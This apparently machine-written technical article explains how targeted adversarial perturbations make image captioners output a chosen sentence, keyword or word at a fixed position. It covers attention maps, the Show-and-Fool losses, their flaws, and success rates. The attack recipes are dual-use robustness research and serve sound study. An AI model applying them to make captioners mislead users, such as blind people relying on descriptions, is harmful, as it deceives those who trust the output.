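# Targeted adversarial attacks on image captioning: changing a generated word and its attention map

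## What does an image captioner compute, and what is the attention map of a word?

An image captioner is a model that writes a sentence describing an image. Proposed uses include image search, editing tools and describing pictures to people who cannot see them. An adversarial attack on a captioner changes the image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the caption wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker decides beforehand what the incorrect output should be, whether a whole sentence, a keyword, or a single word at a specific position in the sentence.

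Many captioners compute new weights over the regions of the image for each word they generate. These weights, drawn over the image, form the word's attention map, and an attack that changes the word often shifts the map too. The experiments that track single words date from 2017 to 2020, and general vision-language models have since replaced the captioners they used. The older models are still the place to start, because their attention fits in one formula and much of the vocabulary for the attacks comes from work on them.

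### From pixels to words

Captioners of that period have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise its content. The decoder writes words from those vectors. The survey *Deep Learning Approaches on Image Captioning* (Ghandi, Pourreza and Mahyar, 2022) traces this design to machine translation.

Suppose the captioner from *Convolutional Image Captioning* (Aneja, Deshpande and Schwing, 2017) receives an image of a woman playing tennis. Its encoder is VGG16, a network whose layers slide small filters over the image and shrink it in stages. The last of these stages produces a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each containing a vector of 512 numbers. For an input 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square, although its vector also depends on pixels outside that square. Further layers of VGG16 condense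 the grid into one vector for the whole image, and the decoder receives both the grid and this vector.

The decoder begins with a start marker and the image. From these it computes a score, or logit, for each of the 9,221 entries in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. If "a" comes out on top, the captioner writes "a", feeds it back in to predict the second word, and carries on until an end marker wins or the caption reaches fifteen words. With $I$ for the image and $S_1, \dots, S_N$ for the words, the log probability of the whole caption is

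$$\log P(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(S_t \mid I, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}).$$

Each word depends on the image and on the words before it. After "a woman is playing", "tennis" is a reasonable guess even without the image. A model's language prior is its tendency to produce likely word sequences regardless of what the image shows.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search instead keeps the *k* best partial sentences, extends each by one word, again keeps the best *k*, and finally returns the sentence with the highest total score. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), which became the standard early captioner, used beam search with *k* = 20. Switching to greedy decoding lowered its score on BLEU, a quality measure explained below, by about two points. The choice also matters to an attacker, because greedy decoding outputs a word whenever it has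 the top logit at its position, whereas beam search may drop the sentence containing that word in favour of one with a higher total score.

The decoder is trained with teacher forcing, which means it receives the correct previous word from a human caption even where it would have predicted a different one. This simplifies training, but the decoder later has to continue from its own words, which it never did in training. Attackers also use teacher forcing when they compute a perturbation, feeding the decoder the words they want it to generate.

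### Scoring a caption

The usual dataset is MSCOCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), which contains photographs with about five human-written captions each. Vinyals and colleagues list 82,783 images for training, 40,504 for validation and 40,775 for testing. Later authors often redivide the first two groups. Aneja and colleagues, for example, train on 113,287 of those images and hold back 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

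Three automatic scores recur in this literature:

- BLEU is the share of word sequences in the generated caption that also occur in the human ones; BLEU-1 counts single words, and BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the shares for sequences of one to four words.
- METEOR pairs up the words of the two captions, accepting stems and synonyms, and combines precision with recall.
- CIDEr compares the generated caption with all the human captions of the image and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset.

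None of the three scores suits a one-word attack particularly well. If an attack swaps the fifth word in a caption of ten different words, the new caption still has a BLEU-1 of 0.9 and a BLEU-4 of about 0.66 against the original, even if the swap replaces "woman" with "dog". Exact checks on the chosen word are better for one-word attacks, and the scores are more useful for judging how close an attack came to a complete target sentence.

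### Attention over regions

Show and Tell cannot produce an attention map because its encoder reduces the picture to a single vector, which enters the decoder once, before the first word. The decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory (its hidden state) from word to word, so any information about the picture used for the tenth word must have survived nine updates of that memory. Vinyals and colleagues also tried feeding in the image at every step, but the results were worse, which they attributed to the network fitting noise in the image.

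*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) instead keeps the grid, which has 14 × 14 cells and so gives 196 region vectors. Before each word, a small network scores every region from its vector and the decoder's previous hidden state. A softmax turns the 196 scores into positive weights that sum to 1. In the "soft" version, the decoder then receives the weighted sum of the region vectors; in the "hard" version, it receives one region's vector, drawn at random with the weights as probabilities. Soft attention is differentiable throughout, so ordinary gradient methods can train it, and an attacker can trace a pixel's effect on a word through the attention weights.

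Because the attention scores depend on the hidden state, a word's attention map depends on the earlier words as well as the image. If the third word is replaced by hand and the image stays the same, the fourth word's map may change.

Two details of the soft version make its maps harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes each region towards a total weight of about one over the whole caption, which spreads the attention around the picture. They also multiplied the weighted sum by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each word. The map shows how the weight divides among regions but not the value of the gate, and a low gate can make the contribution of all the regions small.

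The convolutional captioner of Aneja and colleagues has no hidden state. Its decoder consists of three layers of masked convolutions, filters that run over the sentence and take in only past words. Write $d_j$ for the decoder's activation at word position $j$, $c_i$ for the feature vector of region $i$, and $W$ for a learned linear layer. The attention weight of region $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(W(d_j) \cdot c_i\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{49} \exp\big(W(d_j) \cdot c_k\big)},$$

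and the attended image vector is the sum $\sum_i a_{ij} c_i$ over the 49 regions. The dot product is large when $W(d_j)$ and $c_i$ point the same way, so $W(d_j)$ acts as a query against which the model compares every region.

For example, if three regions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing by this sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights. A region that scores one point higher than another gets 2.718 times the weight, so modest changes in the scores can change the map substantially.

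The vector $c_i$ appears both inside the exponential and in the sum, so the same numbers set a region's weight and supply its content. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the three region vectors are (2, 5), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The scores are again 2, 1 and 0, and the attended vector is (1.58, 3.60). If the first region changes to (2, −5), the scores and the map stay the same, but the attended vector becomes (1.58, −3.06). Changing that region's first number instead would change both the weights and the content. An attacker who alters the pixels alters the $c_i$, and the effect on the map depends on the direction of that change relative to the query.

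In each of its three layers, the model computes separate attention weights and adds the attended vector to the word embedding (the vector that represents the word). Each word therefore has three attention maps, and the second and third build on the image information added by the first layer. The decoder also receives the whole-image vector with every word, so some information about the image reaches the caption without appearing in any map. The captioner gets a good deal of information this way, since it scored almost as well on CIDEr without attention as with it (0.906 and 0.912 with greedy decoding, 0.929 and 0.952 with a beam of three).

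Aneja and colleagues overlaid the attention weights on several photographs. The weights concentrate on the broccoli, the bench or the toothbrush when the model predicts those words, and spread almost evenly over the grid for "a", "of" and "on" (an even spread would give each cell about 0.02). The paper does not say which of the three layers these weights come from. To turn their grid into a picture, Xu and colleagues enlarged the weights sixteenfold and blurred them with a Gaussian filter, so the smooth outline of a bright patch is partly an effect of the blur. They also noted that the image areas feeding neighbouring cells overlap heavily. Researchers dispute whether even a sharp map explains why the model chose a word.

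### Attention in current vision-language models

Current vision-language models join an image encoder to a large language model and caption images when prompted. In the Qwen3-VL family, the encoder computes features for small patches of the image (Qwen, 2025). A connecting network then merges each 2 × 2 block of these features into one visual token, a vector of the same size as those the language model uses for pieces of text. The visual tokens and the text form one sequence.

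Each layer of the language model has many attention heads, and each head computes its own weights over that sequence. The weights are still a softmax of dot products, but each head derives two vectors from every token, a key for computing the weight and a value that supplies the content. The convolutional captioner used $c_i$ for both. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. As *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, the added features share the original grid, so one image position has several feature vectors.

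The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,152 attention maps for each predicted token, and a long word can take several tokens. Researchers combine these maps in different ways to make them easier to inspect. *RAVE* (2026) averages over all layers and heads. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) averages over all heads in six of the 36 layers. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages the heads within a layer, keeps only the weights on visual tokens and rescales them to sum to one.

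The rescaling is necessary because the weights in these models sum to one over the image, prompt and generated text together. But it discards the total attention on the image. If a head gives three image tokens weights of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02, the rescaled map is 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Halving all three weights gives the same map, even though the image then receives half as much attention.

That loss matters because the image's share of attention changes as the model generates its answer. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, measured this share in eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. It peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens, then declined as attention shifted to the model's own earlier text. The decline appeared whether they averaged over layers and heads or took the maximum. Their tasks required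 long chains of reasoning, and a one-sentence caption would probably end before much of the decline.

Averaging across heads can also hide the useful ones. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* that the average map in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, was sparse and noisy. A few individual heads, such as the 24th in layer 14, reliably marked the object that a phrase in the prompt referred to. Three heads out of thousands were enough to locate objects about as well as some models trained for this task.

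Attention to the image also varies across layers. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.6-7B, visual tokens hold most of the total weight only in the early layers. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of models that report objects not in the picture, also finds the strongest weights on the image in the first two layers, but locates the heads that connect image and language mainly in layers 10 to 17. Sammani and Deligiannis took the strongest head in each layer of Qwen3-VL and found that attention to the image peaked in the middle layers and was low in the early ones. The results depend on the model and on how the weights are summarized. A head's effect on the answer also need not follow its weight on the image, as Kim, Kang and colleagues showed in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (2025). "The attention map of a word" is nearly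 a definite object for the older captioners, but for current models the phrase means little without specifying which layers and heads were used.

### The terms of an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input image, computed to make a model give a wrong output. Its size is called the distortion, and researchers usually measure it with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from −1 to 1, shifting every value by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 3.88, while shifting one value by 1 gives 1 on both. Neither norm perfectly measures what a person would notice, as Nicholas Carlini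 and David Wagner acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Distortions from two studies are comparable only if both use the same pixel scale.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must give the output the attacker chose. The distinction is simple for a classifier, which has a fixed list of labels. A captioner with 9,221 vocabulary entries and fifteen positions has about 3 × 10⁵⁹ possible word sequences, and many of them describe the same picture correctly, so "wrong" is a matter of judgement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced targeted attacks on captioners in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), made this point to argue against treating each caption as a separate class.

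The attacker's target can be strict or loose. Suppose the captioner writes "a woman is playing tennis" for the original image. With a targeted caption, it must instead produce a complete sentence word for word, such as "a cat is lying on a bed". A targeted keyword, such as "dog", only has to appear somewhere in the caption. A partial caption fixes the words at some positions and leaves the others free. A one-word substitution changes one word of the original sentence and keeps the rest, as in "a dog is playing tennis". The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the stated criterion, so a 90% rate for keywords is not comparable to a 90% rate for complete sentences.

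Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies them partly on this basis. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each pixel on the logits. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients, and can typically only submit images and read the output. The attacker can still compute a perturbation on a different model, to which they have full access, and try it on the target. A perturbation that also works on the target is said to transfer.

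## How can a change to the pixels make a captioner write a chosen sentence or keyword?

Chen and colleagues tested their white-box attack, Show-and-Fool, on Show and Tell, the captioner without attention. The attack adjusts the pixels a little at a time until the caption changes. The target can be a complete sentence or a set of keywords. The two versions share one optimisation problem and differ only in the loss, which measures how far the captioner's output is from the target.

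### Distortion against success

Let $I$ be the image, with its $n$ pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $\delta$ the perturbation. The attack minimises

$$c \cdot \text{loss}(I+\delta) + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad I+\delta \in [-1,1]^n.$$

The second term is the squared L2 distortion, and the constant $c$ controls how much the attack distorts the image to lower the loss. If $c$ is too small, the optimization leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but distorts the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner, who developed this form of attack for classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, recommend the smallest $c$ that succeeds. When they attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger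 distortions.

Chen and colleagues search for a suitable $c$ for each image. They start at 1 and multiply by ten until the attack succeeds, then try the value midway between the highest failure and the lowest success. If 1 fails and 10 succeeds, they try 5.5, and if that succeeds too, they try 3.25. They test five values per image, with a run of 1,000 steps for each, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. One run took about 38 seconds on a 2017 graphics card, so each image took a little over three minutes.

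Keeping pixels within their allowed range complicates gradient descent. Clipping out-of-range values after each step disrupts optimisers such as Adam, which carry momentum from earlier steps. Clipping inside the loss creates flat regions where the gradient is zero and a pixel can get stuck. Show-and-Fool uses a change of variable from Carlini and Wagner. It sets $y = \operatorname{arctanh}(I)$, writes the altered image as $\tanh(w+y)$, and optimises $w$, which can take any value. For example, a pixel of 0.8 has $y = 1.10$. Adding 0.5 to that gives a new pixel of 0.92, and adding 5 gives 0.99999, still below the limit of 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the choice among these three methods made little difference with the better losses.

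### Two losses for a complete sentence

Write the target sentence as $S_1, \dots, S_N$, with the end marker as $S_N$. During the attack the decoder runs with teacher forcing on these words. One possible loss is the negative log probability of the target:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(S_t \mid I+\delta, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}).$$

The other loss, which Chen and colleagues use for their main results, compares logits. With $z_t^{(k)}$ for the logit of word $k$ at position $t$, it is

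$$\text{loss}_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}.$$

The inner difference is the highest score among the other words minus the target word's score. Once the target word leads by $\epsilon$, which is set to 1 in these experiments, increasing its lead no longer reduces the loss.

Suppose the second word of the target sentence is "dog". At that position, "dog" has a logit of 3.2, and the highest-scoring other word, "cat", has 5.0. The difference adds 1.8 to the loss, and the gradient pushes "dog" up and "cat" down with equal strength. Some steps later, "dog" is at 5.5 and "cat" at 4.0. The difference is now −1.5, but the loss for a position can't go below −1, so small changes in either logit no longer affect it. This position then gives no gradient, and the optimiser can improve the target words that don't yet lead by 1. If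 the lead of "dog" later falls below 1, the gradient returns.

The log-probability loss has no such cut-off. If "dog" and "cat" were the only words, the probability of "dog" would rise from 0.14 to 0.82 between those two states, and the loss would fall from 1.95 to 0.20. The loss would still push "dog" higher, but at only 18% of its maximum strength.

Chen and colleagues recommend the margin loss for testing captioners in general because the derivative of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is close to 0 when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Taking the logarithm removes most of this problem, because the derivative of $-\log p$ is $p - 1$, which is close to −1 when the target word is very improbable. The problem returns if the computer rounds $p$ to exactly zero before taking the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner observed this on classifiers trained with defensive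 distillation, which made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. Show and Tell had no such defence, and the two losses did about equally well on it.

### From single words to the whole sentence

The margin loss handles one position at a time, but under greedy decoding the captioner writes the whole target sentence if every target word has the top logit at its position, given the target words before it. The captioner starts from the same image and start marker as in the attack, so it computes the same first logits and writes $S_1$. Once it has written $S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}$, it feeds back the same words the attacker supplied, so the logits at position $t$ also match those in the attack and it writes $S_t$. By induction, it completes the sentence, and it stops there if the end marker also has the top logit at the next position.

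Chen and colleagues' printed formula leaves the end marker out of the sum, so nothing in the loss prevents the captioner from continuing after the last target word. This may matter little in practice, because their captioner treats the full stop as a word, and the end marker is nearly certain to follow it.

If the captioner gets a word wrong, such as the third, it continues from a beginning that the attacker never fed in. The leads secured at later positions no longer apply, even if the loss at those positions is as low as it can go.

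The guarantee fails under beam search, which ranks sentences by total probability. Suppose the target is "dog sitting". At the first position, "dog" has probability 0.50 and "cat" 0.18. After "dog", "sitting" has 0.30 and seven other words have 0.10 each. Each target word's logit exceeds every other word's by more than 1, so the margin loss is at its minimum. But after "cat", the captioner gives "sleeping" a probability of 0.90. The totals are 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.150 for "dog sitting" and 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162 for "cat sleeping", so beam search with a width of two returns "cat sleeping".

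A different sufficient condition for both decoders is that the target sentence has a total probability above one half, which means a log-probability loss below 0.693. Each prefix of the sentence then also has a probability above one half, so no other sequence of the same length can be more probable at any step. The condition isn't necessary, since the attack can succeed at much higher losses.

Chen and colleagues probably used beam search, since their released code has a beam size setting and their paper lists the top three captions for each example image. Their success rates are still valid because they compared the captioner's actual output with the target. Some failures may come from the mismatch between the loss and the decoder.

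### The normaliser that is not constant

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, found an error in the derivation of the margin loss. (This is a different group from the one behind *Show, Attend and Tell*.) The log probability of a word is its logit minus a normaliser, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits:

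$$\log P(S_t \mid \dots) = z_t^{(S_t)} - \log \sum_{k} \exp\big(z_t^{(k)}\big).$$

Chen and colleagues treat the normaliser as a constant and drop it, which turns the task into maximising the sum of the target words' logits. But the normaliser at each word position is computed from every logit there, and the perturbation changes those logits. It also depends on the preceding words, so it differs between sentences even for the same image.

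The error would matter for an attack that only maximised the target logits. Suppose the perturbation raises the logit of the target word "dog" from 3.2 to 6.0 and the logit of "cat" from 5.0 to 9.0. If these are the only two words in the vocabulary, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.14 to 0.05 even though its logit rises by 2.8.

The faulty step in the derivation does not affect the margin loss, because this loss subtracts one logit from another at the same position. Converting the two logits to log probabilities would subtract the same normaliser from each, so the difference between the logits equals the difference between the log probabilities. The word with the highest logit therefore also has the highest probability. The log-probability loss is also unaffected, because it includes the normaliser.

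Xu and colleagues also tested both versions on Show and Tell, with 1,000 images and five target sentences for each. Maximising the raw logits produced the exact sentence in 52.3% of attempts and the margin loss in 65.9%, a difference consistent with their objection. These rates can't be compared with those Chen and colleagues report, because this test used one fixed trade-off between loss and distortion for all images instead of searching for one per image. It also set the margin constant to 10,000 instead of the original 1. No word ever leads by 10,000, so the attack kept increasing the lead of words that already ranked first. The same test included two new methods, which can also fix words at chosen positions.

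Their second criticism is that the margin loss compares words one position at a time, given the target's preceding words, and never compares whole sentences. This is enough for greedy decoding, because the induction relies only on those word-by-word comparisons, but under beam search it can let another caption outscore the target, as "cat sleeping" did.

### Keywords anywhere in the caption

The keyword loss uses whichever position is closest to producing the keyword. For keywords $K_1, \dots, K_M$, it is

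$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_{t}\ \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\Big\}.$$

If "dog" trails the leading word by 6.0, 1.8, 7.5 and 3.1 at the first four positions, the minimum is 1.8, so the gradient acts only on the second position.

Those gaps depend on the words the decoder has received, and here the attacker has no target sentence to feed it. Chen and colleagues start with the caption of the original image. After every five optimisation steps, they caption the altered image again and feed in the new sentence. For example, if "dog" replaces "cake" in "a cake that is sitting on a table", the logits at all later positions change, and the gaps computed after "a cake" are out of date. A run of 1,000 steps involves about 200 of these updates, so the objective changes repeatedly during optimisation.

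Two keywords can also compete for one position. Suppose that at the second position "dog" has a logit of 5.0, "cat" 4.9, and every other word less than 3. "Dog" then contributes −0.1 to the loss and "cat" 0.1, so the loss is nearly as low as it would be if both words were about to appear, even though only one can fill the position. Chen and colleagues therefore add a gate that replaces the gap for "cat" with a very large number wherever another keyword is already the top word. The minimum for "cat" then has to come from another position, perhaps the fifth, where the gap is 2.4, and the optimiser starts raising "cat" there.

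An attack with the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" made the captioner describe a photograph of a cake as "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee", at a distortion of 1.284. The captioner generated the other words in the sentence. Its second-ranked caption described the dog holding the frisbee in its mouth but did not mention a cat.

### How often the attacks succeeded

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images from the MSCOCO validation set, using a trained Show and Tell model whose encoder was Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google. Each target sentence was the caption that the same model had written for another random image, and the keywords were nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from such captions. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a captioner can only produce the kinds of sentence it has learned, so a model trained without the passive voice could not write a passive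 sentence. The results therefore show how easily an attacker can move the captioner from one of its usual sentences to another, but not whether an attacker can make it write any sentence at all.

A sentence attack counted as a success only if the caption matched the target exactly, and a keyword attack only if the caption contained every keyword. The distortions are averages over the successful attacks.

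| Target | Success, margin loss | Mean L2 distortion | Success, log-probability loss | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentence | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |

Most differences between the success rates are too small to interpret, since 0.4 percentage points is four images in a thousand. The log-probability loss needed less distortion for every kind of target. This is unexpected, because it performed worst of the seven losses that Carlini and Wagner compared on classifiers.

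The three-keyword attack needed more distortion on average than the full-sentence attack, although its goal is less strict. Any image that produces the full target caption also produces three words taken from it, so the smallest perturbation for the keywords cannot be larger than the smallest one for the sentence. The extra distortion must come from the search, during which the input sentence changes and the minimum can jump between positions. The keywords in each set came from a single caption, so they already went together. Words that rarely appear in the same sentence would probably be harder.

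A distortion of 2.213 is very small for an Inception-v3 input, which has 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. The root-mean-square change per value is 0.0043 on a scale from −1 to 1, about half of one step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Rounding the values to save the image as a file could therefore remove part of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner round their images before they count a success, and sometimes have to repair the attack after rounding. Chen and colleagues do not mention rounding.

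The sentence attack failed on 4.2% of the images. At $c = 10$, the top five captions of these images had a BLEU-1 of 0.725 and a BLEU-4 of 0.415 against the target. Show and Tell and *Show, Attend and Tell* scored only 0.649 and 0.352 against each other when describing the same unaltered photographs, so many of the failures were probably close to the target in content. Raising $c$ to 10,000 increased the images' distortion from 3.4 to 23.3 and left the scores almost unchanged. In *Supplementary Material for Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues report two failed attacks on *Show, Attend and Tell* that came close to their targets. One caption omitted only "in the background", and the other added "and a cord" after the last target word.

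When the three-keyword attack failed with $c$ at 10,000, every caption still contained at least one of the keywords and 58.6% contained two, for an average of 1.59. A 4.0% failure rate on 1,000 images would mean 40 failures, but the published percentages fit a total of 29, so this test seems to have used fewer images than the others.

### Attacking only the image classifier

Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker can change a caption by attacking only the encoder. For example, if a perturbation makes the encoder classify a photograph as broccoli, the caption might mention broccoli too. They used 800 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. They applied two established attacks on classifiers: Carlini and Wagner's, and the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeatedly changes each pixel by a small step in the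 direction given by the sign of its gradient. Both attacks made Inception-v3 assign the chosen wrong label to every image.

The captions matched the target much less often. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded in 22.4% of cases, with a mean distortion of 2.870, and the gradient sign method in 34.5%, with a mean distortion of 15.596. These rates use a lenient criterion, under which a caption passed if it had any word from the target label or from up to five levels of broader terms above it in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. For example, "food" counted for broccoli.

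A perturbation that changes the classifier's label may not change the caption, because the classifier's last layer and the decoder apply different learned weights to the same kind of feature vector. Suppose the vector has two numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the classifier chooses "dog" over "cat" when $f_1$ is positive, while the decoder does so when $0.3 f_1 + f_2$ is positive. For a photograph of a cat, both numbers are −1. A perturbation that moves only $f_1$ to 1 changes the label to "dog", but the decoder's score rises only from −1.3 to −0.7, so the caption still mentions a cat. An attack on the classifier need not change $f_2$, because the label doesn't depend on it.

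Training on captions may have widened the gap, because it can also adjust the encoder's weights. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the classifier they attacked had the adjusted weights or the original ones. If it had the original ones, the perturbation also had to transfer from one version of the encoder to another.

Chen and colleagues do not report how many captions of the unaltered images would have passed, though some surely would have. The broader terms for broccoli include "garden truck", and since single words counted, a caption about a parked truck could apparently pass as broccoli. The share of captions that the perturbation changed towards the target is therefore probably lower than 22.4% and 34.5%.

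Chen and colleagues conclude that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a perturbation aimed at a label seldom changes the caption to match. An attack on the encoder alone could still work if it aimed at the whole feature vector. Show and Tell's decoder receives nothing else from the image, so a photograph altered to have exactly the same features as another would get the same caption. The amounts of distortion required also don't suggest a large difference in difficulty. Carlini and Wagner needed an average distortion of 0.96 to make Inception-v3 assign a random wrong label, on a pixel scale half as wide, which corresponds to 1.92 on the scale used here. A complete sentence took only slightly more, 2.213, although the images differed and Carlini and Wagner searched longer for small perturbations.

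## How can an attacker fix the word at one position?

A keyword attack aimed at "dog" succeeds wherever the word appears in the caption, as in "a man walking a dog" or "a dog on a beach". An attacker who wants "dog" to be the third word needs a stricter target. *CAPatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier attacks on captioners by whether they insert a word, fix its position, remove it or replace the whole sentence. The table shows what each word-level goal requires of a captioner that originally wrote "a woman is playing tennis".

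| Goal | Target | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword anywhere | "dog" | "a man walking a dog" | "a cat on a bed" |
| Partial caption | "a _ dog" | "a brown dog on a beach" | "a dog on a beach" |
| One-word substitution | "a dog is playing tennis" | that sentence only | "a dog is playing with a ball" |
| Word removal | no "woman", the rest still accurate | "a game of tennis on a court" | "a cat on a bed" |

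The target of a one-word substitution is still a complete sentence, so the losses for complete sentences apply unchanged. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) attempted such a substitution by altering colours and textures to make "dog" the second word. Partial captions and word removal need new losses because the attacker has no full sentence to feed the decoder.

### A word in the middle of a sentence

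Changing a word mid-sentence also changes the decoder's input for every later word. Suppose the attacker wants "dog" in place of "woman" and the rest of the caption unchanged. After "a woman is playing", the word "tennis" might have a probability of 0.7. After "a dog is playing", the language prior favours "with", and the probability of "tennis" might fall to 0.05 although the photograph still shows a racket. The perturbation then also has to raise the probability of "tennis", which the captioner predicted correctly before the attack.

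Another problem is that the probability of the target word depends on the words before it, which the attacker has left free. For example, "dog" may be likely after "a brown" but unlikely after "a small". A perturbation can even make "dog" more likely after both adjectives but offset that gain by switching the captioner's output from "brown" to "small".

### Summing over the free words

Xu and colleagues, the 2019 group that criticised Show-and-Fool's derivation, were the first to attack partial captions. Let $O$ be the set of fixed positions and $H$ the set of free ones. The probability that the fixed words all appear in their places is the sum over every way of filling the free positions:

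$$P(S_O \mid I+\delta) = \sum_{S_H} P(S_O, S_H \mid I+\delta).$$

For example, the target might be "a _ dog", where "a" is certain. The second word is "brown" with probability 0.5, and "dog" follows "brown" with probability 0.6. The second word is "small" with probability 0.3, and "dog" follows "small" with probability 0.2. If "dog" never follows any other word, the target's total probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Free words after "dog" don't change this total, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1.

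The attack maximises the logarithm of this sum minus $\lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2$. A large $\lambda$ has the same effect as a small value of Show-and-Fool's constant $c$, because $\lambda$ multiplies the distortion and $c$ multiplies the loss.

With a vocabulary of 9,221 entries, three free positions before the last fixed word can be filled in about 780 billion ways, far too many to sum their probabilities at every step. An attack can also make the fixed word likely overall and still fail, because the captioner commits to one word at a time. Suppose the second word is "brown" with probability 0.40, "small" with 0.35 and "old" with 0.25, and "dog" follows them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The sum for "dog" is 0.70, but if "cat" has the other 0.6 after "brown", greedy decoding writes "a brown cat". A beam search of width two would find "a small dog", which has a probability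 of 0.315, against 0.24 for "a brown cat".

### Estimating the words, then changing the pixels

Xu and colleagues' first method is generalised expectation maximisation, a standard technique for problems with unknown quantities. It alternates between estimating the free words from the current image and updating the pixels while holding those estimates fixed.

The estimate is a set of weights $q$ over the possible fillings. For any such weights,

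$$\log P(S_O \mid I+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{S_H} q(S_H) \log \frac{P(S_O, S_H \mid I+\delta)}{q(S_H)}.$$

The right-hand side is easier to optimise because the logarithm now applies to single sentences, and the log probability of a sentence is the sum of its words' log probabilities. The two sides are equal when $q$ gives each filling its probability given the fixed words. In the example, "brown" contributes 0.30 of the total 0.36 and "small" contributes 0.06, so the exact weights are 0.83 and 0.17.

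The printed update approximates these exact weights. It works through the free positions from left to right and weights each candidate by its probability given the preceding words, ignoring the fixed words that come later. For "brown" and "small" that gives 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.625 and 0.375 after rescaling to sum to 1. The bound then corresponds to a probability of 0.32, below the true 0.36, and raising the bound no longer guarantees that the true probability rises. The shortcut does match how the captioner writes, since the captioner chooses the second word before it generates "dog". Compared with the exact weights, the shortcut puts more weight on making "dog" follow "small", which would help if the captioner chose "small". Xu and colleagues do not compare the two versions.

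The pixel update uses Adam to raise the weighted sum of log probabilities, and the two steps alternate up to 50 times. To keep the sum manageable, Xu and colleagues consider only the three most probable words at each free position. Three free words then give 27 fillings, and each additional free word triples that number. Because graphics card memory was limited, they chose the fixed words from positions two to seven when they fixed only one, two or three words. They skipped the first position because it is nearly always "a".

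### Beating the strongest rival

Their second method, a structural support vector machine with latent variables, works with one way of filling the free positions at a time. It starts by choosing the most probable word for each free position, from left to right. For example, it completes "a _ dog" as "a brown dog".

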